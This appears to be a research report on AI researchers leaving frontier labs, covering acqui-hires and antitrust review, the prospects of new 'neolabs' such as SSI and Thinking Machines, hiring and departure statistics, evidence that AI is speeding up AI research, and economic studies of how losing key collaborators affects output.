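Most of these startups also had little prospect of catching up on their own. Goldman describes the first three deals as a refuge for companies that couldn't raise enough to pay for compute. Developing a single leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than Character.AI's $150 million round would have covered. If Character.AI would have stopped competing anyway, Google removed a rival that was already failing.

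Inflection is a harder case because it had raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, so money was a less immediate problem. Kazimirov (2025), in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, examines whether the Microsoft, Amazon and Google deals were attempts to absorb future competitors. This is hard to establish because nobody knows how a young company would have developed without the deal.

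Anthropic's history shows why this uncertainty matters. Most of its effect on the race came almost five years after its founders left OpenAI. If a large company had hired them in 2023, the frontier would have looked much the same for the next two years, but there would probably be less competition and less spending on compute today. Microsoft may have kept a similar rival from emerging by hiring Inflection's team, although very few startups become as influential as Anthropic.

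### Does the prospect of a deal encourage more people to leave?

A possible acqui-hire makes founding an AI company less risky. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance of building a company that makes her $2 billion and a 95% chance of getting nothing. Her expected gain is $100 million. If there is also a 20% chance that a large company instead hires her in a deal worth $200 million to her, her expected gain rises to $140 million and her chance of getting nothing falls to 75%.

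Investors should also be more willing to fund an attempt at the frontier if they expect to recover their money when it fails. Google paid 2.7 times Character.AI's valuation from the year before, even though the company was about to abandon its original plan.

There is no direct evidence, though, that anyone left a lab because they expected such a deal. The founders of Anthropic, Mistral and Character.AI all left before Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024, so they can't have been counting on a type of deal that barely existed. Acqui-hires may also discourage ordinary employees from joining startups. US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal object that large companies take the star employees and the technology and abandon everyone else. An engineer who expects to be left behind has reason to ask for more pay or to stay at a large lab.

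These returns are discouraging for employees who hope to slow AI by leaving. Even if a startup fails, its founders may end up at a frontier lab with more compute than they had before, as Shazeer did.

### What competition authorities have decided

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger. Microsoft hadn't bought the company, but it had hired nearly all of Inflection's team and licensed its technology, which the authority treated as acquiring a business. The authority then cleared the deal because it thought Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to do much harm.

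The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger but never ruled on whether it harmed competition. Inflection's revenue was too low to trigger an automatic EU review, but seven member states asked the Commission to examine the deal. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in another case that countries can't refer mergers they have no power to review themselves. The Commission is now encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires that fall below the usual thresholds, according to Torys.

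US authorities have investigated such deals but haven't blocked any in the table. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using acqui-hires to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) says the FTC is watching such deals particularly closely in the AI industry. A company can break the HSR rules by structuring a deal to avoid reporting it, so its intentions matter as well as the contract.

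The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia and Groq may test this. It began shortly after the companies announced their deal in December 2025, and investigators have since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc reports that the investigators could seek fines but are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. An Nvidia spokesperson called Groq's story an example of the American system "working as designed".

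Stricter rules would make these deals slower and riskier for buyers, which might keep some startups independent for longer. They would do much less to keep researchers away from the largest labs, because merger law governs deals between companies. A researcher can simply change jobs, as Shazeer did when OpenAI hired him from Google without needing to license anything.

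## How many labs founded by leavers became rivals at the frontier?

In a count of 20 of the better-known companies started by researchers who left a frontier lab, only Anthropic has become a frontier lab itself. Mistral came close in 2024, and large companies absorbed four others. But more than half of the 20 started in 2024 or later, and Anthropic took about three years to produce a record-setting model, so some of the newer companies could still catch up.

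### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They wanted to build safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, without selling weaker models along the way. Fortune (2024) reported that they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

SSI has raised about $8 billion without releasing anything. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. According to Verdict, Nvidia didn't disclose the amount, and the last figure comes from a Bloomberg report.

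In mid-2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI, and the company turned it down. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence group, and Sutskever replaced him. SSI has about 50 employees.

The Nvidia deal should give SSI about ten times as much compute, through access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI chips. Before the deal, SSI relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. NVIDIA (2026) says it made the deal after getting rare access to SSI's secret research. This suggests SSI has some results, but Nvidia isn't a neutral judge because it hopes to sell SSI a lot of chips.

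In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said the company was about to launch its first language model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). By 14 November SSI had gone 29 months without publishing a model, product or paper, and FutureSearch (2026) gave it a 5% chance of showing anything before the end of the year.

A researcher who wants to leave OpenAI without speeding up the race might prefer a lab that publishes nothing, because competitors would have nothing to copy and no product to respond to. But competitors may still react to a secretive lab, as the 2022 rumour about Claude suggests.

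### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, started in February 2025 and has operated more like an ordinary business. That July it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, the largest seed round on record at the time. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October and helps developers fine-tune open models, or train them a little further for a particular job. Nvidia has since invested and says the two companies plan to install at least a gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027.

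Thinking Machines has had trouble keeping its founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, an early member of the team. Reports that two other researchers were leaving came out the same week. Zoph reported to OpenAI's head of applications, not its head of research, and left again that June.

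Six months after the January exits, Thinking Machines released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses about 41 billion at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). Anyone can download it, though Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that the company may not release later models the same way. The later Inkling-Small scored slightly higher than Inkling on the ECI.

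| Model | ECI | Point gap | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | 150.17 | 12.3 | 281 days |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 148.73 | 13.8 | 342 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 157.33 | 5.2 | 133 days |

OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had passed Inkling-Small's score in October 2025, about nine months earlier. The true lag is slightly longer, because Inkling-Small came out after Inkling but Epoch AI gives both models the same release date. Kimi K3, from a Chinese startup, came out a day after Inkling and was less than half as far behind the record.

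Thinking Machines lost three co-founders and still produced a respectable first model, though not one that threatened OpenAI or Anthropic. FutureSearch gave it a 6% chance of entering the top ten models before 2028.

### The new labs of 2025 and 2026

Investors call companies like these "neolabs". The investment firm Radical Ventures counted more than 40 that had raised about $40 billion over three years. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT. More than 40 of the neolabs' founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs in the survey combined.

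Many of these labs are pursuing alternatives to models like GPT and Claude. David Silver, who left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, calls human data a fossil fuel and wants systems that learn from their own experience. Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs because he doesn't think language models will reach human-level intelligence. AMI works on "world models", which learn to predict the next state of an environment instead of the next word.

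Reflection AI, which former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, is closer to the established labs in approach. It grew from about 60 people to 230 in a year and rents computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month. Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, in October 2026.

Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 to speed up scientific research with AI. In December it raised $1.2 billion in a round led by Radical Ventures, according to a Financial Times story summarised on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and DeepMind, also works on AI for science. Humans& is harder to classify. Forbes described it as a frontier lab in October 2025, when it reported that a researcher from xAI was in talks to raise $1 billion for it.

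FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* estimates when six of the new companies will first have a frontier model, meaning one that ranks in the top five on a recognised index or that independent experts judge to be as good:

| Company | Raised | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | about $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
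| Thinking Machines | more than $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

These dates are very rough. In another forecast, FutureSearch put SSI's median at early 2029, two years sooner. The forecasts also put companies with unusual methods at a disadvantage, since a successful world model might not appear on an index of language models. But in all of the forecasts, none of the six is likely to be a rival within the next year or two.

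### Counting the rivals

The count covers companies founded since 2017 by researchers leaving a frontier lab to build general AI models or develop new ways of training them. It treats Google and Meta as frontier labs throughout. It leaves out firms that work only on biology or robots, such as Jakob Uszkoreit's Inceptive, and those whose founders came mainly from universities.

| Company | Founded | Founders came from | Status in late 2026 |
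|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | Google | Specialised (business software) |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | At the frontier |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Google | Absorbed (Google) |
| Adept | 2022 | Google, OpenAI | Absorbed (Amazon) |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | DeepMind | Absorbed (Microsoft) |
| Reka | 2022 | DeepMind, Google, Meta | Independent but behind |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | Meta, DeepMind | Independent but behind |
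| Essential AI | 2023 | Google | Absorbed (Nvidia) |
| Sakana AI | 2023 | Google | Independent but behind |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | DeepMind | Independent but behind |
| SSI | 2024 | OpenAI | Independent, no public model |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | OpenAI | Independent but behind |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Specialised (physical science) |
| Humans& | 2025 | xAI, Anthropic | Independent but behind |
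| Ricursive Intelligence | 2025 | DeepMind | Specialised (chip design) |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | Meta | Independent but behind |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | DeepMind | Independent but behind |
| Recursive | 2025 | DeepMind, OpenAI | Independent but behind |
| Core Automation | 2026 | OpenAI | Independent but behind |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | Specialised (scientific research) |

Of the 20 labs, one is at the frontier, 11 are independent but behind (counting SSI), four are specialised and four have been absorbed. None has closed outright. Character.AI came closest, but a buyer has agreed to keep its app running. The status of the smaller companies is less certain because private firms disclose little, but any that are misclassified are probably still not at the frontier.

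If a rival is strictly defined as a company whose model has held the ECI record, only Anthropic qualifies, and the share is 5%. A looser definition would include any company that has released a model within 3 points of the best one available that day. That adds Mistral, whose Large 2 was 2.5 points behind in July 2024, and raises the share to 10%. The share could be a little higher, because Epoch's data include no scores for Cohere or Inflection, and either might have come that close for a while.

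Elon Musk's xAI is a borderline case. Musk wasn't a researcher leaving a lab, but he recruited much of the founding team from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record in 2025 but never held it. Including xAI would leave the strict share at about 5% and raise the loose share to 14%, or three in 21.

The nine companies founded before 2024 give a fairer estimate of the odds of becoming a rival, since they have had roughly as long as Anthropic needed. One of the nine (11%) is a rival by the strict definition and two (22%) are by the loose one. Large companies absorbed four (44%). These rates are very uncertain because there are so few cases. A standard 95% confidence interval for one success in nine runs from less than 1% to 48%.

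These odds are mildly reassuring for an employee who worries that leaving with colleagues might create another Anthropic, but less so given how much the one success came to matter. Companies that fall short can also bring new money into the race.

### Why most of them fall behind

The new companies have raised billions of dollars, but far less than the frontier labs. Radical Ventures puts the funding of neolabs pursuing general intelligence at $15 billion, compared with nearly $400 billion for the frontier labs. SSI has raised less in total since 2024 than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in three months.

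Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether "compute-poor" labs, which have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, can make up for the shortage by being clever. Its examples are mostly Chinese companies and developers of open models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. The essay considers three ways to keep up and whether each helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, because a method that helps both equally doesn't narrow the gap.

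Epoch AI concludes that labs with more compute are probably more likely to invent better methods, noting that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Most of a lab's compute goes on experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute at larger scales. A lab with little compute could still invent better methods, because scarcity pushes it to be efficient and it can take risks that would be too expensive in a giant training run.

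Copying a method is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. People who change jobs also take ideas with them, which should especially help spinouts. However, a copied method is useful only after a new training run, which might take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy, especially from labs that publish their models.

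The most effective of the three is to train on a frontier model's answers, which people loosely call distillation. It favours followers, since the leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It works less well for small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%. Frontier labs can also keep their best models private, which prevents followers from training on those models' answers.

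The estimate by Ho and colleagues that tripling the compute is worth about four months gives a sense of what this means in time. A lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods would be

4 × (log 10 / log 3) ≈ 8.4 months

behind. If distillation made its compute go three times as far, the gap would shrink to about 4.4 months. Those figures are close to the actual lags of Inkling-Small (about nine months) and Kimi K3 (just over four). The match is partly luck, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute or distillation went into either model, but it suggests that a shortage of compute is enough to explain lags of this size.

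Losing staff makes the problem worse, and Kahn and Goldman describe why neolabs struggle to keep people. Few can match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI offer, and their shares are riskier and harder to sell than those of a company that is listed or about to be. Researchers who want to run large experiments may also get more chips at an established lab, although a neolab with no customers can devote nearly all its compute to research. One former OpenAI researcher said that some people were leaving Thinking Machines because of "insane packages" from OpenAI, and that the lack of a clear product plan had also caused frustration.

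The Chinese startups are a useful comparison because they are also short of compute but don't compete for the same staff. Moonshot's much better result is consistent with Thinking Machines having suffered from losing people as well as from a lack of chips. But Moonshot had already released several generations of models, while Inkling was a first attempt, and that difference could matter just as much.

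### Why was Anthropic different?

Anthropic's founders had an advantage because they had experience building GPT-3 and believed in scaling when both were uncommon. By 2025 the established labs all had experienced teams and knew roughly what to do, so even Sutskever or Murati couldn't take as rare an advantage with them.

Timing helped too, because Anthropic caught up while the record was barely rising. Claude 2 was 6.7 points behind GPT-4 in July 2023, and a gain of 7 points in under eight months was enough for Claude 3 Opus to take the record. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small started 12.3 points behind a record that has been rising by about 14 points a year. To catch up within a year, the lab would have to gain about 26 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

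But an early start can't be the whole explanation. Cohere was two years older than Anthropic, and Inflection was well funded by 2023. Anthropic also found customers for its models, especially programmers, and a partner in Amazon that could supply compute. Its revenue now helps pay for the next model. SSI has chosen to forgo such revenue, and Cohere used its early start to serve businesses instead of competing at the frontier. Still, with only one success to study, it is easy to mistake any distinctive trait of Anthropic for the reason it succeeded, and luck may have played a large part.

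It may be getting harder for labs founded by leavers to reach the frontier. FutureSearch argues that people who back neolabs must doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development, because if it does, the labs with the best models and the most compute will pull further ahead. Epoch AI also thinks this could widen the gap within a few years. The strongest reply, from founders such as LeCun and Silver, is that the established labs' lead in language models will matter much less if those models level off and a different method takes over.

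Radical Ventures accepts that most neolabs won't reach the frontier, even though it has invested in several of them. In its middle scenario, a larger company absorbs the lab or its staff. In its forecast of Reflection AI's compute up to 2028, FutureSearch puts the chance of an acqui-hire at about 25%.

### Who is missing from the count

The true share of rivals is probably lower than the list suggests, because companies with famous founders are easier to find. A company that two little-known researchers started in 2022 and closed a year later may have left almost no trace. If the list missed 20 such companies, the strict share would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

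The companies' youth biases the share in the other direction. Most of the 11 founded since 2024 are less than two years old, and a company that started in mid-2025 and matched Anthropic's pace would take the record around mid-2028. SSI could also already have a strong model that no index includes. Silver's and LeCun's companies might make progress for years before it showed up on a test designed for language models.

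## How fast do labs replace the people they lose?

The leading labs hire at least two researchers for every one who leaves, so they replace lost headcount almost immediately. Replacing the judgement of a few senior people takes longer, but there is little evidence that losing them does lasting damage. OpenAI kept its lead after Meta recruited a group of its researchers in 2025. It is too early to say how much Google DeepMind lost when several leaders left in 2026. AI makes the remaining researchers faster, but it can't yet do the most important parts of their work alone.

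### Hires and departures

In August 2026 the British data firm Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Its main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of research staff a lab hires for each one who leaves. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives these results:

| Lab | Arrivals-to-departures ratio | Yearly growth in research staff |
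|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| Google DeepMind | about 12 (second quarter of 2023), about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

In the year before the analysis, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research hires in the region covering Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

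A ratio of 2 still means that DeepMind is growing, and a lab's ratio can fall even if departures don't rise. A lab that hires 120 researchers and loses 10 has a ratio of 12. If it hires only 20 the next year and again loses 10, its ratio drops to 2. Anthropic's ratio of 22 reflects very fast hiring as well as loyal staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

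Zeki's figures are rough. Public profiles miss some people, and the analysis leaves out managers and executives, whose exits may matter most. Zeki also sells its data, which Zeki Data (2025) advertises as the most accurate of its kind ever created. The records are proprietary, so outsiders can't check them.

Headcounts also leave out differences between people. Noam Shazeer and a newly hired engineer each count as one, though Google paid billions of dollars largely to get Shazeer back. Zeki tried to allow for some of these differences by comparing specialisms. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 19.2% specialised in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, which is not the net loss Nolan describes. These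 data don't show whether the specialists who joined were as good as those who left.

### OpenAI after Meta's recruiting in 2025

Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI in the summer of 2025 for its new superintelligence group. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, an automatically compiled list of publicly reported moves, includes 50 between labs from January 2025 to August 2026. More than half were in June and July 2025, and the busiest route was from OpenAI to Meta, with 14 moves. The recruits included Jiahui Yu, who led work on perception, and Shengjia Zhao, who became the new group's chief scientist. The list is incomplete and may contain errors, so its counts are approximate.

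Meta was competing with OpenAI pay that could already exceed $10 million a year for some top researchers. When Safe Superintelligence had tried to hire from OpenAI earlier, OpenAI reportedly made counteroffers that included retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more.

OpenAI could absorb these losses in part because it was hiring so fast. Its ratio of 5.7 covers the same year as Meta's recruiting campaign. It also began to win researchers from other labs, and a separate count by Keenable lists six who joined between January and August 2026. Meta had trouble keeping people too. Keenable's *Talent flows out of Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab* tracks four exits from Meta to OpenAI and Thinking Machines, though these weren't necessarily people Meta had hired in 2025.

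GPT-5 came out in August 2025, too soon after the exits to show whether they had hurt OpenAI. GPT-5.5 Pro is a better test because it came out nine months after the busiest month of recruiting. OpenAI's lead on the ECI was then nearly twice as large as at GPT-5's release. It might have led by more with its old staff, but it didn't stall. Meta returned to within a few points of the frontier with its new group, so the moves probably sped up AI development overall.

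### Google DeepMind after the exits of 2026

DeepMind's losses in 2026 were more senior. In June, Shazeer left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. On 5 August, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Minutes later, news broke that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years at Google. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Google had made Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals the technical leads of Gemini in 2024, and it lost all three within about two months.

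Google promoted from within to replace Hassabis, as OpenAI had done when Anthropic's founders left. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over day-to-day management of the lab. According to Keenable, DeepMind also hired Barret Zoph in August, two months after he left OpenAI for the second time.

Google was already struggling with its models before the August exits. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, announced in May, had missed three release dates by mid-August. Artificial Analysis said that Google's best available model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab. Losing Shazeer in June may have contributed to the later delays, but the delays may also have contributed to the August exits. Current and former staff told Nolan that people left partly out of frustration over Google's position in the race, and also because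 of low morale, competitors' pay and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

Google then released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Argon scored above the trend on Google's internal index of capabilities. In November, however, Google's best model was still far behind OpenAI's on the professional tasks in GDPx.

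Google has given two different explanations for its improvement. In October it attributed Argon's score to more compute and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These explanations could both be true if the tools began to help more after Argon, or if they helped without making progress faster. The lab has just lost several famous researchers, so its executives have a reason to emphasise causes that don't depend on them.

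It is too early to judge how much the exits harmed Google. The first Gemini 4 model came out 69 days after Dean's exit became public, and Kavukcuoglu was already saying in September that its release was near, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. The people who left must have done much of the work on it. A fairer test would be a model that Google plans and trains without them, which will probably not appear until 2027. The effect of Jumper's exit may never show up in such a test, because he was best known for AlphaFold, not Gemini.

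### What takes longest to replace

Researchers learn to judge which experiments to run by seeing many succeed or fail, which is hard to do quickly. Most can practise on small models, but few have ever had to decide whether to stop one of the largest training runs or change its settings halfway through. Much of what researchers learn is also specific to their own lab's software, data and past failures, so a hire who did the same job at a competitor brings valuable experience but still has to learn how the new lab's systems behave.

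A lab may also have to wait for such a person to start. DeepMind reportedly stops some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months after they leave, while still paying their normal salaries, as Nolan describes. By then, some of what the person knows may be out of date.

One departure can also lead to others, because researchers want to work with people they admire. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, followed him to Anthropic shortly after he left. Mira Murati had hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced Thinking Machines. SignalFire found that by 2025, engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to move the other way, and eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. A lab needs longer to restore its reputation than to offer its staff more money, which it can do within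 days.

DeepMind's policies probably weakened its appeal to researchers. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers to keep useful methods from competitors. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that hiring and retention worsened at about the same time. One former engineer said people had joined a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Some of these accounts come from people who chose to leave, but they suggest that a new head of research can't restore the lab's appeal if the work has changed.

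### Does AI make researchers easier to replace?

How much departures slow a lab depends on whether AI does research by itself or helps people do more of it. Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers, and AI doubles the lab's output. If AI does half of that work by itself, losing 100 researchers reduces output by 5%. If AI instead doubles each researcher's output, losing 100 reduces the lab's output by 10%, the same as without AI.

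So far the evidence fits the second case better. Google reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on compute, staffing and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up but could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

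METR's estimate is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, and its estimate was 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

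Other estimates of how much AI helps each person are similar but rest on weaker evidence. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) said AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gave reasons to suspect they were overestimating. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

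Faster coding doesn't replace someone whose main contribution is to decide what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested that skill separately. They gave an AI model a research problem and let it design experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI agent, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to direct the same coding agent. On each of the eight tasks, they compared the models with the best human attempt:

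compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed for the same score.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to get equally good results. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months throughout both periods.

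AI may therefore already be a good replacement for someone who chooses experiments on small, well-defined problems. But TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving or manage a training run on thousands of chips. It also gives the model a quick and reliable score for each attempt, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could have been due to chance.

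The best human experts also first measured how much their results varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the experts' solutions nor the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component, so the test provides little evidence about whether humans or AI would invent the next transformer.

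AI could soon substitute for the researchers labs lose. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that models would before long contribute to the most important work on their own. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI research, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. If the researchers are right, senior staff who want to slow a lab by leaving would have more effect now than in a year or two.

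## What happens to firms and teams in other fields when key people leave?

Losing a key person usually hurts their close collaborators for years, but studies of scientists and inventors find little harm to other colleagues at the same institution. Organisations suffer more when people leave as a group, when they found a competitor, or when their posts stay empty. AI researchers sometimes leave in groups and found competitors, but frontier labs rarely have trouble filling posts.

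### Why economists study deaths

Sudden deaths give cleaner evidence than resignations because they have nothing to do with how the work was going. If the dead person's collaborators then do worse than similar people who didn't lose a collaborator, the death is probably the cause.

Unlike someone who resigns, someone who dies suddenly can't hand over their work, which makes the loss more disruptive. But they also don't join a competitor or recruit their old colleagues, so studies of deaths leave out some of the harm a resignation can do.

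### What close collaborators lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 of their co-authors at American medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose own eminent co-author was still alive. After the death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal influence, fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group and didn't recover.

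Unfinished joint projects can't explain most of this decline. The average pair had last published together nine years before the death, and the co-authors' output fell by about 5% even excluding papers written with the star. Those who worked on the most similar topics lost the most. Losing a star with more grant money was no worse than losing one with less, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the loss of the star's ideas was mainly what hurt the co-authors.

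They also expected the deaths of less distinguished scientists to do much less damage. But Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, found a similar effect among ordinary inventors. They used American tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, paired each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, and compared the two groups' co-inventors. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4% less than the others, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15% lower. Averaged over all the years after the death, the drop in citations was about 9%, close to the figure for the stars' co-authors. Patents and papers differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that people who aren't famous can also be hard to replace.

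Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to team-specific capital, the skills and knowledge useful only when particular people work together. Two researchers may have learned which of each other's hunches to trust, for instance. The more closely a pair had worked together, the more the survivor lost, and most of the loss was in patents the two would have produced jointly. The evidence also suggests that this capital builds up over several projects rather than coming from a lucky match at the start. So even a lab that immediately hires an equally able replacement has to wait for the new partnership to develop.

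The partner's seniority also matters. Losing a co-inventor who earned more than the remaining inventor did the most damage, while losing one who earned less had no clear effect.

The damage appeared gradually, partly because inventions take time. It showed up sooner in fields where inventors patent quickly. AI labs release models every few months, so a loss of this kind should take much less than eight years to appear.

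### What happens to everyone else

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" academics in April 1933. By the end of 1934 it had removed 13.6% of the physicists at German universities, 13.1% of the chemists and 18.3% of the mathematicians. Some departments lost many people, including Albert Einstein and other leading scientists, while others lost nobody. Waldinger (2009) used this difference in *Peer Effects in Science* to study the scientists who stayed at Germany's 33 universities between 1925 and 1938.

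Losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years. Dismissals had no detectable effect on the output of other scientists in the department. In the published version of his paper (2012), Waldinger found that even very eminent scientists did not affect the productivity of their local colleagues.

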